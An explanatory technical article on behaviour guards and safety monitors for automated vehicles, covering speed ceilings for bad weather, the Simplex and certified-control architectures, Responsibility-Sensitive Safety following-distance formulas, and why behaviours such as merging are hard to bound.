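# Behaviour guards for automated vehicles: which behaviours can be bounded, and how speed limits are set for weather and visibility

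## What a behaviour guard is and where it sits in the vehicle

A behaviour guard is a simple, trusted check on what an automated vehicle does. It compares a command, such as a target speed or a planned path, with a stated bound and triggers a correction when the command falls outside that bound. Safety engineers want these checks because driving software has become too complex to prove safe, but they can thoroughly test and inspect a short program that compares two numbers.

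A car is driving on a motorway in heavy rain. Its planner, a neural network trained on recorded driving, outputs a target speed of 100 km/h. The road is straight, the lane is clear and the posted limit allows it. A separate piece of software, the behaviour guard, has a speed ceiling, which is the highest speed permitted in the current conditions, say 70 km/h in this rain. The guard compares the two speeds and sends 70 km/h to the throttle and brakes instead. It needs no model of lanes or other drivers, but choosing the ceiling accounts for most of the difficulty.

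### From sensing to command

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) ties that definition to an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a given ADS is meant to work, including weather, geography, time of day and type of road. If the ODD excludes heavy rain, the ADS should not drive in it. A speed ceiling matters in rain that the ODD includes, where the car may drive but not at its full speed.

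*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a loop in which an ADS monitors its surroundings, analyses the situation, plans, and executes the plan. Planning usually has three steps. One function picks a manoeuvre, such as staying in lane; another generates a path and speed profile that avoids obstacles; a third computes the steering, throttle and brake inputs that follow the path. A behaviour guard can sit after any of these steps. A guard placed after the path planner can check the speeds intended for the next few seconds. One placed just before the throttle and brakes can check only the current command, but no later component can undo its correction.

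Törngren and colleagues propose a second, simpler channel, a "safety supervisor", that takes over when the main channel fails. They argue that running two copies of the planner and comparing them may keep the vehicle running when one copy breaks, but leaves the problem of proving the planner safe unsolved. One cause can also bring down both copies, and if the designers make the two channels different, they must decide which to follow when the outputs disagree.

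Some newer systems use an end-to-end driving model, which turns sensor data directly into a planned path or driving commands, with no separate list of detected objects for a guard to inspect. A guard can still check the output. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer in the company's robotaxis that verifies the trajectories a generative model produces. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Waymo does this because even the best AI models "still hallucinate". Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument because it competes with firms that rely on single end-to-end models, but the argument can be judged separately from that interest.

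### The monitor arrangement

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the fullest plain account of guards for such systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues wrote the templates at the consultancy Adelard for the British defence laboratory Dstl. They had in mind a transport vehicle on reasonably well-managed terrain and a surveillance drone.

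They start with a component that engineers cannot fully assure. Their example, a plausible claim for the technology of the time, is a tracker that identifies 80% of the pedestrians who are visible for at least one second. No one would accept that rate as the only protection for people on a road, so they surround the component with a monitor, which consists of one or more guards and the recovery actions that the guards trigger. The component still does the difficult work, but engineers now need the strongest evidence for the monitor, which is small enough for them to provide it.

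A monitor can protect a whole vehicle or a single part. Bloomfield and colleagues describe guards that protect the rest of the vehicle from the errors of a camera-based sensor, which uses machine learning to classify objects. Bloomfield and colleagues also allow for guards at the level of the whole system, where the check on the 100 km/h command belongs.

The arrangement is much older than automated cars. Nuclear power plants have protection and limitation systems that act when the plant nears an unsafe state. In aviation, the practice is called run-time assurance. Bloomfield and colleagues adapted their diagram from a 2017 ASTM International standard for bounding the flight of drones that contain complex functions. Törngren and colleagues trace safety monitors to the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller runs until the system nears the edge of a region fixed at design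 time, then a simpler, well-proven controller takes over.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested this arrangement on a modified Yamaha golf cart in which a neural network recognised people and vehicles in camera images. A lidar, which measures distance with laser light, formed part of the safety monitor. It covered the camera's blind spot and overrode the driving software when an object came within the safety distance. In laboratory tests the lidar failed to detect some obstacles in the blind spot or measured their distance poorly, and its logs showed that the cart should have stopped much earlier than it did. When a guard fails to intervene in an unsafe action, engineers call it a miss. The opposite error, intervening when the action is safe, is a false alarm. The cart's distance software made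 a similar error when it sometimes classified an object at a fixed, safe distance as too close, and a single brake instruction then brought the cart to a complete stop.

A guard also gives little protection if it relies on the same bad data as the component it watches. In the rain case, a film of water on one camera could corrupt both the planner's view of the road and the guard's estimate of visibility. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask for an analysis of how separate the sensor and guard are. Complete independence is rare in practice. In the earlier experiments with conventional software that the golf-cart team reviewed, adding a second, differently built version cut the probability of failure by one or two orders of magnitude on average. This was usually much less than independent failures would have given, because different developers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases.

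### The operational envelope

Every guard needs a boundary to enforce. Bloomfield and colleagues call the region inside that boundary the operational envelope and set three requirements for it. The region must be safe. It must also be effective, meaning that the vehicle can still do its job there. A 5 km/h speed limit, for example, would fail this requirement on nearly all roads, though it would be safe on many. Finally, engineers must be able to describe the region in terms that they can assure more readily, and to a greater extent, than the machine learning itself. Feasibility also depends on whether the monitor can detect when the vehicle crosses the boundary and act on it.

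A guard that checks only whether outputs stay within an envelope may not detect unreliable outputs inside it. In some learned components, a slight change of input produces a large change of output, which often means that the output is unreliable. For example, a planner's target speed could jump between 40 and 65 km/h from one moment to the next without exceeding a limit of 70 km/h.

### Three types of guard

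Bloomfield and colleagues divide guards by what they watch.

An environment guard monitors the vehicle's surroundings and trips when the system is known or likely to perform badly in them. On a car, it might be a rain sensor that trips when the rain is heavier than any in the planner's training data. Large differences like this are fairly easy to measure directly, but subtle ones that show only when several inputs are combined are harder to measure.

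A health guard monitors the system's internal state for signs that its outputs are unreliable. Suppose a network labels a shape ahead as a cyclist. One technique, attribution-based confidence, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, concentrating the changes on the features that most influenced the label, and measures the proportion of copies that the network still labels "cyclist". A low proportion means the label is fragile. A high proportion does not guarantee that the label is correct, because an input quite unlike the training data can produce a stable wrong answer, so Bloomfield and colleagues would use the technique only alongside other guards.

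A behaviour guard monitors the system's inputs and outputs and trips when a value violates a bound. The check on the 100 km/h command is an example. A speed limit that drops in bad weather also requires input from the environment guard, because a measurement of the surroundings has to set the limit before the behaviour guard can check a value against it.

### Machine learning inside the guard

Guards could use machine learning, but Bloomfield and colleagues exclude it from their worked example because a guard must be more trustworthy than the component it monitors. Machine learning would make the guard more complex, might make its behaviour impossible to verify, and would rule out some traditional engineering techniques for building confidence in software. They call the exclusion "a reasonable design choice" rather than a requirement. If a guard does use machine learning, they suggest using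 only algorithms that can be verified, or justifying confidence in the guard by its measured reliability instead of its correctness.

The exclusion is hardest to maintain for the subtler guards. One candidate for an environment guard is a network trained to output a confidence value *c* along with its prediction *P*. During training, the prediction is scored after a shift towards the true answer *T*:

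*P′* = *cP* + (1 − *c*)*T*

A low *c* therefore reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction, while a separate penalty on low *c* discourages the network from outputting a low value for every input. The resulting *c* can flag unfamiliar surroundings, but it is not a probability, so engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing and recalibrate it whenever the model changes. Bloomfield and colleagues also doubt that a confidence value from inside the network is different enough from the network to serve as a monitor on its own. A speed check has none of these problems if conventional instruments and formulas set its upper limit.

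Developers have not all settled on the kind of guard used in the 2021 design. Waymo (2026) describes its "non-negotiable" validation layer as an independent, AI-based system that monitors every trajectory its driving software proposes. The layer has the position and purpose of a behaviour guard, but because it is AI-based, the argument that a guard deserves trust because engineers can verify it by traditional means does not apply. Waymo needs other evidence, such as a record of how reliably the layer catches bad trajectories. However, a learned check may be able to judge manoeuvres for which no one can write a simple bound.

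### Recovery actions

When a guard trips, the vehicle has to do something. Bloomfield and colleagues name four possible recovery actions and note that others will be specific to the application:

- course correction, in which the monitor temporarily overrides the vehicle's control algorithm;
- degraded operation, for example at reduced speed and with reduced capability;
- halting the current operation by temporarily entering a predefined safe state from which the vehicle can recover;
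- aborting, which means returning to the starting point or entering a safe failure state from which the vehicle cannot recover.

Replacing a single command of 100 km/h with 70 km/h is closest to a course correction. Holding the car to 70 km/h until the rain eases is degraded operation. The European Commission lists the same measure, a reduction in maximum operating speed, among the temporary restrictions an ADS may apply in conditions such as adverse weather. Bloomfield and colleagues implement the recovery actions in conventional software, for the same reason they use it for the guards.

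Stopping is not always the safest response. A stop aims to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Törngren and colleagues point out that a car that simply stops in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel may create a new danger. The vehicle needs enough working capability to reach a better place first. A guard that intervenes too often undermines confidence in the system's stability and can constrain the learned component so tightly that it becomes less effective.

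### The 2021 passage on behaviour guards

Bloomfield and colleagues write that engineers cannot build a behaviour guard for everything a system does, and that the hardest cases are complex behaviours for which an operational envelope "cannot be easily defined". Some behaviours may also be acceptable only in some circumstances. Their example is the maximum allowed speed, which "may need to be adjusted to a lower limit in bad weather".

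The passage describes two separate difficulties. The first is that some behaviours are hard to bound. Whether a merge into dense traffic is safe depends on gaps, closing speeds and what other drivers are about to do, so it is hard to define all the safe merges. The second is that some bounds change with the conditions. A speed limit in rain is easy to express as a single number, but that number has to change with the weather. Bounds of this second kind were already familiar in robotics. Törngren and colleagues cite a monitor for a mobile robot whose velocity must not exceed a set value while its arm is unfolded. That monitor only has to detect whether the arm is folded, whereas a vehicle has to measure how heavy the rain or fog is.

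Bloomfield and colleagues are more hopeful about guards on a system's plain inputs and outputs. Developers will probably know the permitted range of each variable from the requirements or from simulation, so a guard should catch invalid values and large departures from normal ones. They expect less from guards on the direct output of a learned component, because small changes in input can have large effects and the envelope is hard to determine. Monitoring those outputs over time can still expose some problems, such as an outdated model.

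They do not define bad weather or explain how to calculate the lower limit in the weather example. They also give no procedure for identifying which behaviours a guard can bound.

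## Deciding whether a behaviour can be guarded

Bloomfield and colleagues turn their requirements for an operational envelope into two questions. Is there an envelope that is safe, effective and easier to assure than the learned component? Can the monitor detect when the vehicle leaves that envelope and bring it back? If either answer is no, the behaviour cannot be fully guarded.

A speed limit of 70 km/h on a wet motorway passes both tests. One number describes the region, the car can still complete its journey inside it, the wheel sensors measure speed directly and the brakes reduce it. Few behaviours are this simple, and the second test is made harder by the time recovery takes. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Simplex architecture allows for this. Its designers define a safe region, which excludes collisions, and inside it a smaller recovery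 region, from which the backup controller can always keep the vehicle safe. The backup takes over when the vehicle reaches the edge of the recovery region.

The gap between the two edges can be large. If a guard needs half a second to detect a breach and apply the brakes, a car at 72 km/h travels 10 m before it begins to slow, and the boundary has to include those 10 m. But a margin that is too large makes the envelope useless. For example, if a car keeps a very long distance to the vehicle in front, other drivers will keep pulling into the space.

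Bloomfield and colleagues held workshops to collect objections to their own argument, and one objection was that a guard might take too long to finish its checks. They suggest using a simpler guard, but Jackson and colleagues argue that simplifying the guard helps only to a limited extent on a road.

### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive. A verifiable monitor is small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing. A tolerant monitor intervenes only when the proposed action is a real safety risk, so it gives few false alarms. A sensitive monitor keeps the vehicle safe across a wide range of typical conditions, with few misses. They claim that a conventional monitor, which relies on its own simplified perception of the road, cannot have all three properties.

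Their examples show what each pair costs:

- A verifiable and sensitive monitor is easy to build if it never lets the car move. A less absurd version treats every nearby lidar reflection as an obstacle, and it will brake for snowflakes on an empty road.
- A verifiable and tolerant monitor is equally easy if it never intervenes. Automatic emergency braking is the useful version. It uses radar to decide when the car in front is dangerously close, but it may brake too late to prevent the crash.
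- A tolerant and sensitive monitor has to tell real hazards from harmless ones. Systems based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules with formulas developed at Mobileye, can do this because they use the car's full perception, which is too complex to verify.

Adjusting a monitor's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. For example, a monitor that trips when 10% of the lidar points show something within a critical distance will miss a motorcycle that accounts for less than 10% of the points. If engineers lower the threshold until it catches the motorcycle, snow will trip the monitor more often. An algorithm that separates snowflakes from motorcycles would fix both errors but would bring back the complexity that the monitor was supposed to avoid.

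Jackson and colleagues argue from examples and do not offer a proof, so they write only that having all three properties together "seems inevitably" to need complex perception. They accept that a monitor lacking one of the properties can be worth having, but claim that it is not sufficient to ensure safety.

Their own solution is to stop the monitor from interpreting the scene. The main controller, which may contain neural networks, must submit a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensor signs these readings, so the controller can choose which ones to include but cannot alter them. The monitor can check this evidence easily, even though it is hard to find.

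In their lidar example, the controller deletes the points it classifies as snow and submits the rest to the monitor as a certificate. Each remaining point is evidence that nothing blocked the beam between the sensor and the place where it reflected. The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points span the width and height of the lane, and that no two neighbouring points are too far apart. If the controller deletes a fallen branch by mistake, the gap makes the last check fail. Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted certificates in the confetti and rejected them when the team made the controller delete the points from the cables. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller, and the team proved that code correct by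 hand.

The certificate has limits. A paper bag and a falling rock leave holes of the same shape, so the monitor will stop for either. A tall, very thin object can fit between the points. A bug in the controller can make a certificate invalid and stop the car on a clear road. The approach also assumes that a logical argument can justify the controller's decisions, which may not hold for an end-to-end driving model.

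Later work has treated the conflict as a trade-off that engineers can shift. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) applied certificates to three railway shunting signs that differ mainly in the angle of a pattern. A neural network proposed a sign, and a short program checked the angles. On 28,283 generated images, the check cut the smallest network's false detections from 4,597 to 2. It also rejected some correct detections, so the share of signs found fell from 58% to 50%. The check cannot recover signs that the network misses, and the prototype was not yet verified. The large reduction in false detections was also for objects with an unusually simple geometric definition.

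*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) challenges the premise that a sensitive monitor needs sophisticated perception. It argues that to avoid hitting an obstacle, a car must detect it and measure its distance, but need not identify it. The paper takes an existing lidar algorithm that uses geometry instead of learning and works out how tall an obstacle must be, at each distance, for the algorithm to be certain to detect it. This makes the monitor verifiable, and sensitive within stated conditions. One condition is that each beam returns from the first solid object it meets, which fog, dust or rain can prevent. The paper allows for this only partly, by shortening the assumed range, so the snow problem remains.

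That monitor also braked when there was no danger. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reports simulator tests of it, with ten runs each. With the learned driver set up to overlook an obstacle in its own lane, the car crashed in every run without the monitor and in none with it. The monitor had no information about lanes, and when the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, where it posed no danger, emergency braking ended nine of the ten runs. When the monitor could use the lane markings detected by the learned component, seven of the ten runs finished.

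That improvement has a price, which they calculate for the case in which the lane detector and the learned obstacle detector fail together. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane fault upsets the vehicle's planning, *f*₂ the same for an obstacle fault, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane fault also corrupts the monitor. The probability of failure is

- *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ without a monitor,
- *f*₁ with a monitor that uses no learned input,
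- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with a monitor that reads the lane markings.

If all three probabilities were one half, these would be 75%, 50% and 62.5%. The guarantee covers only obstacle-detection faults and assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. The tests took place in clear daylight, and crossing traffic remains an open problem. Nobody in this line of research has yet shown all three properties together in snow or among moving road users, the conditions that prompted the claim.

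### Three reasons why a guard may not be feasible

Engineers who conclude that a behaviour guard is "not feasible" may mean any of three things, and each calls for a different response.

Sometimes no one can write a precise boundary for a behaviour. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) sets out to translate the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety into formal logic but leaves out two as "too vague for formalization". These rules require the vehicle to be careful where visibility is limited and to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

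A rule does not belong in this group just because its wording is vague. "Keep a safe distance" is vague, but *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes how researchers working with legal experts made the German version precise. They used court rulings and the rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speedometer reading, which gives 50 m at 100 km/h. A boundary exists if competent people can agree on a number or formula without losing most of the rule's purpose.

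In other cases the boundary is clear, but the guard lacks the information to apply it. Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, turned parts of the UK Highway Code into automatic checks. One rule requires the road to be sufficiently clear before a driver overtakes. They derived a formula for the distance required and tested it in a simulator, with a car passing a parked vehicle while another car approached. With 58 m available, the check passed an aggressive overtake, which needed about 40 m, but failed a medium or relaxed one. Whether the distance was safe therefore depended on how the car planned to drive, and Harper and colleagues had deliberately withheld the plan from the checker. A checker without the plan can assume the most cautious driving style, but it would then have rejected the run with 76 m available, which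 the simulated car completed safely.

An onboard guard could read its own vehicle's plan, but it cannot read another driver's or detect a vehicle hidden by a hill. Harper and colleagues also analysed a video of a real overtake in which a dip and a slight bend hid an oncoming vehicle. Every check passed at the start, but about six seconds later the three that concerned the oncoming vehicle failed simultaneously. The formula was sound, but at the start it lacked the information it needed about the hidden vehicle.

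In the remaining case, the boundary exists and the guard can measure the behaviour, but the boundary moves with the conditions. Maximum speed is the clearest example. A fixed limit such as *v* ≤ 70 km/h becomes *v* ≤ *v*ₘₐₓ(*c*), where *c* stands for the present conditions, such as visibility and grip. The guard still compares two numbers, but engineers have to supply the function *v*ₘₐₓ and a measurement of *c*. Both are ordinary engineering tasks, though not always easy. Speed can therefore have a guard as long as its limit follows the conditions. If the car cannot measure *c*, as with a patch of ice it has not reached yet, that hazard becomes a measurement problem, and engineers have to set the limit for worse conditions than the sensors show.

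### Why motion is easier to bound than a network's output

The choice of quantity to monitor matters as much as the choice of behaviour. Physics limits how quickly a vehicle's speed can change. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, loses less than 3 km/h in a tenth of a second. A guard that samples speed ten times a second can therefore predict the next reading closely and has time to act as the speed approaches a limit.

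The output of a learned component has no physical inertia, so it can jump after a small change in input and still stay inside its envelope. If an estimated distance jumps from 40 m to 70 m, a simple range check accepts both values, even though one of them could lead to a crash.

Labels are harder still to guard, because they have no order and no distance between them. Bansal and colleagues review four fatal crashes, including one in which the perception system kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ignored the person as a result. Each label could have been a permitted value, so checking them one at a time might not have revealed the fault. A limit on how fast the output may change would catch some of these jumps, but a child running out from behind a van also produces a sudden change. The guard would have to distinguish real changes from errors, which is the task of the component it is supposed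 to check. The behaviours below are therefore things the vehicle does, such as holding a speed or crossing a line.

### Sorting seven behaviours

The table applies the tests to seven behaviours. "Simple guard" means one that engineers could plausibly verify.

| Behaviour | Can engineers write a boundary? | Can a simple guard measure what it needs? | Does the boundary move? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
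| Speed | Yes, one number | Speed, yes; conditions need further sensors | With grip and visibility | Guardable |
| Cornering force | Yes, a limit on sideways acceleration | Yes, from speed and curve radius; grip is harder | With grip | Guardable |
| Following distance | Yes, a formula using both speeds | Mostly, with radar or lidar | With speed and grip | Guardable |
| Stopping at red | Yes, the stop line | Only with a reliable reading of the right signal | With the signal | Guardable if the reading can be trusted |
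| Yielding to a pedestrian about to cross | Only by reference to intention | Position, yes; intention, no | With the pedestrian's intention | Partly guardable |
| Merging by negotiation | Only at the extremes | Gaps and speeds, yes; the other driver's response, no | From moment to moment | Outer limits only |
| Obeying a police officer's gestures | No | No | With each gesture | Not guardable |

Cornering force can be guarded in much the same way as speed. Sideways acceleration equals the square of the speed divided by the radius of the curve, so a car travelling at 20 metres per second on a curve of 100 m radius has a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared. The guard can calculate this from the planned path before the car enters the bend. To guard following distance, the system must also measure the motion of the vehicle ahead, which radar and lidar can do without identifying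 the type of vehicle.

The rule to stop at a red light is simple, but checking it is difficult because the guard has to find the signal, read its colour and match it to the lane. Bloomfield and colleagues consider it plausible to claim that a detector using 2021 technology correctly identifies 95% of the traffic lights in one city, but they would hold that claim with only 60% confidence. They also suggest that a guard using satellite positioning might remove 80% of false detections. A map of known signals makes this sort of check possible, because a light detected where no junction exists is probably an error, but the map does not show what colour a real light is.

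A guard can stop the car for a pedestrian already in its path, but it can't easily identify one who is about to step into it. If the guard stops the car for everyone within a metre of the kerb, the car will halt repeatedly for people waiting for a bus, but if it ignores them all, it won't stop for the one who is about to step out.

A police officer's gestures fail every test for whether a behaviour can be guarded. Jackson and colleagues observe that developers use machine learning for perception because no one can state briefly what output each input should produce. An arm signal from someone who may or may not be a police officer is an extreme example of this problem. Gestures also interfere with guards that otherwise work. If an officer waves traffic through a red light, a guard that enforces the light would prevent the car from following a lawful instruction.

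### Merging into dense traffic

A car is travelling down a slip road towards a motorway, and its lane ends in 150 m. Vehicles in the nearest motorway lane are moving at 72 km/h (20 m/s), with no large gaps between them. An engineer wants a guard that permits safe merges and blocks dangerous ones.

The most cautious rule allows a merge only when everyone else can carry on undisturbed. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, quote the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety paper's objection that this reading of carefulness is over-cautious and would make the vehicle block traffic. For example, if the guard requires two seconds of clear road in front of the merging car and two behind, then at 20 m/s the car needs a gap of 80 m plus its own length. If the motorway drivers all follow one another at two seconds, the gaps between them are only 40 m, so the car can never merge, even though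 every driver on the motorway is behaving well.

The engineer could accept a smaller gap. Traffic researchers call the smallest gap a driver is expected to accept the "critical gap", but *Understanding the merging behavior patterns and evolutionary mechanism at freeway on-ramps* (2021) notes that real drivers sometimes merge into smaller ones. Suppose the guard allows gaps of 25 m or more. A 5 m car entering the middle of a 25 m gap has 10 m in front and 10 m behind. If the driver behind eases off, the merge is uneventful. If that driver is travelling 5 m/s faster and does not react, the cars collide in two seconds. A 25 m threshold permits both merges, and a threshold high enough to block the second also blocks the first.

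A guard could also account for closing speed by using time to collision, which is the distance between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. This would reject the fast-approaching driver, but it gives no warning when two cars travel at the same speed a metre apart, and it changes abruptly when either driver touches a pedal. *EvoEye* (2026) tested monitors on simulated cut-ins, which are merges seen from the point of view of the traffic already in the lane. Safe and unsafe cases could have similar positions and speeds just before the manoeuvre. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, a time-to-collision monitor caught none of the impending crashes in the cut-in scenario and 1.6% in a second scenario. A learned monitor caught 54.3% in the second scenario, but it lacks the simplicity that would let engineers verify it.

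A good merge differs from a bad one in how the driver behind responds, so the engineer might permit a small gap only when that driver is making room. This is close to how people merge, but the guard cannot measure willingness. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2020) reviews statistical models that estimate the probability of a merge from the gap, speed, acceleration and remaining length of the ramp. Some allow for differences between drivers and for effects that change during the manoeuvre. The guard would still need a cut-off to turn the probability into a yes or no, and any cut-off will block some merges when the driver behind is willing to make room and permit some when that driver is not.

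Drivers often make room because a car has started to edge over. A guard that forbids this first move until there is clearer evidence that the other driver is yielding can therefore remove that driver's reason to yield. Manas and colleagues describe the same difficulty at a four-way stop, where a vehicle that never nudges forward "might sit forever" because people expect some assertiveness.

A last attempt calls a merge safe if the driver behind can avoid a collision by braking no harder than a stated limit. This gives an exact formula, and the guard no longer has to predict what the driver will do. But the limit is hard to choose. A low limit requires long gaps, so the car gets stuck again, while a high one permits merges that force an emergency stop on a driver who may be looking at a phone.

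Refusing to merge also carries risk. The car gets nearer the end of the slip road with each gap it rejects, and if it stops there, it has to join 72 km/h traffic from a standstill, which needs a much larger gap than the ones it rejected. A speed guard can always fall back on a lower speed, but a merging guard cannot rely on "do not merge" being safer at the end of a slip road.

### Guards that only exclude collisions

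Defenders of guards reasonably reply that a guard only has to exclude collisions, which everyone agrees are unacceptable. It does not have to define good driving, because the learned planner can evaluate whether a merge is polite, efficient and well timed.

Bansal and colleagues expressed this reply mathematically in 2022. Let *x*ₜ be the vehicle's position at time *t* and let *O*₁ to *O*ₘ be the areas that the obstacles occupy. The vehicle avoids every obstacle exactly when *x*ₜ lies outside their union, *O*₁ ∪ *O*₂ ∪ … ∪ *O*ₘ. A planner can therefore avoid them all without separating one from another or identifying any as a lorry or a wall, so the guard has much less perception to do. If the obstacles are moving, however, the guard needs to know the areas they will occupy in the next few seconds, which depend on what their drivers do.

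The reply is well supported when the danger is directly ahead. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports simulations of a separate braking monitor. When a vehicle in front braked, the monitor missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. In those 75, the automated vehicle approached a stopped vehicle slowly and never reached the braking thresholds. Only 18 trials in this set needed no braking, too few to judge false alarms. In another set, the monitor braked unnecessarily in 799 of 71,497 such trials, or 1.1%. The monitor's designers kept the false-alarm rate low by reserving it for sudden intrusions and leaving slower-developing hazards to the main system.

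The same idea gives less protection on the slip road. A collision-only guard can veto a merge into a space that another vehicle already occupies, or a merge after which no physically possible braking could prevent a collision. These bounds are simple enough to check and would stop the worst errors of a faulty planner. But most merges in dense traffic fall between these cases and a merge into a roomy gap, and whether they end in a collision depends on the other driver. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of that framework, states that the framework's responses prevent collisions only while others behave within a prescribed range. If another driver cuts in recklessly, under the framework the automated vehicle is not responsible, but the crash still happens. Late braking is also a poor recovery here, because a car that brakes halfway into the lane exposes its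 side and rear to the traffic behind.

Stopping in a dangerous place is harder to guard against, because a vehicle that does so may satisfy every collision rule. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) considers a car that has to cross two lanes and stop on the shoulder. Collision rules are necessary but not enough for this, because a car that only keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead can remain trapped in its original lane. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) examines the same manoeuvre and aims to prove that the car can fall back on collision avoidance if other vehicles change speed unexpectedly. The fallback prevents a collision but gives up the goal of reaching the shoulder.

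An overcautious guard can harm other people. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that cautious behaviour can increase the risk to society when it holds up emergency vehicles, a kind of loss that is not the main focus of current safety terminology. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a survey of how automated vehicles stop, cites San Francisco's transport agency on repeated incidents in which these vehicles blocked fire stations and entered emergency scenes. One of the objections that Bloomfield and colleagues had listed to their own design was that overzealous guards can make the wider system unsafe.

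Excluding collisions is therefore a sound minimum for a guard, and it covers most of what matters for speed and following distance. To exclude dangerous stops as well, engineers must also bound where the vehicle may stop. A map that marks tunnels, level crossings and fire-station exits can provide part of that bound. The rest depends on events such as an ambulance approaching from behind, which a monitor limited to the corridor ahead cannot detect.

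## Writing guards for behaviours with a definable boundary

Following distance has a clear boundary. Before software can check that a car is keeping a safe distance, engineers have to decide how many metres are safe at the present speeds, what to assume about the driver ahead, and what the car must do when the gap is too short. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) made these decisions for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the Mobileye framework, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

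### A minimum following distance

The calculation starts from a bad case in which the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, during which it may be accelerating. It then brakes to a stop, perhaps less hard than the car in front. The gap is safe if the two cars never touch.

Let *v*₁ be the speed of the car behind and *v*₂ the speed of the car in front. The car behind responds after a time *ρ*, accelerates by at most *a* until then, and afterwards brakes by at least *b*₁. The car in front brakes by at most *b*₂. The minimum safe distance is

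*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² / 2*b*₁ − *v*₂² / 2*b*₂

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the response takes 0.5 seconds, the possible acceleration is 2 m/s², the car behind brakes at 4 m/s² and the car in front at 8 m/s². The terms are then:

- *v*₁*ρ*, the distance the car behind covers at its present speed before it responds: 12.5 m;
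- ½*aρ*², the extra distance if it is accelerating: 0.25 m;
- (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² / 2*b*₁, its braking distance from the 26 m/s it has now reached: 84.5 m;
- *v*₂² / 2*b*₂, the distance the car in front covers while it brakes, which the formula subtracts: 39.1 m.

The result is about 58 m, and most of it comes from the difference in braking. If the car behind could also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², it would need only 16 m.

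The assumption about the car in front is harder to settle because the car behind cannot know how hard it can brake. If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance is 66 m, and a car following at 58 m will hit it. Engineers could assume a higher value for *b*₂, but the gap then grows towards 97 m, the distance needed behind a car that stops instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally if every car treated the one ahead as stationary. They want regulators to set these values, which can differ for wet roads, ice and snow.

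The proof also requires *b*₁ to be smaller than *b*₂. The cars are then closest either at the start or when both have stopped, and the formula covers only those two moments. A car with good brakes behind a heavy lorry breaks this condition. If the car can brake at 8 m/s² and engineers assume that the lorry can brake at only 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of zero at 25 m/s. But the car would still gain nearly 2 m on the lorry before its stronger brakes took effect, so a guard for such a car needs a second formula.

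The guard enforces the distance by continually comparing the measured gap with *d*. When the gap falls below *d*, the car may accelerate by no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake by at least *b*₁ until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still too short, it must not move off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following these rules never hits the one in front, as long as the car in front does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. Each period with too short a gap ends without a collision, either with a safe gap or at a standstill.

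In heavier traffic, the guard calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle and applies the strictest. It never has to analyse the whole scene at once, which helps keep the program small. This works only because the rules were chosen so that they cannot conflict. If they also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the guard could have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

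RSS uses a different formula when two cars are heading towards each other in one lane. Because both cars are closing the gap, it adds their stopping distances, and it assumes that the car on the wrong side brakes harder. Suppose both are driving at 15 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before. If the car on the correct side brakes at 3 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s², they need about 90 m between them.

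### Checking a plan against everything others could do

RSS needs a new formula for each kind of encounter. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff, 2019) describes a more general check, developed at the Technical University of Munich. Several times a second, a safety layer between the planner and the controller predicts every place that each nearby road user could lawfully reach in the next few seconds. The car may follow a path only if the path keeps it out of each of those places at the times when another road user could be there.

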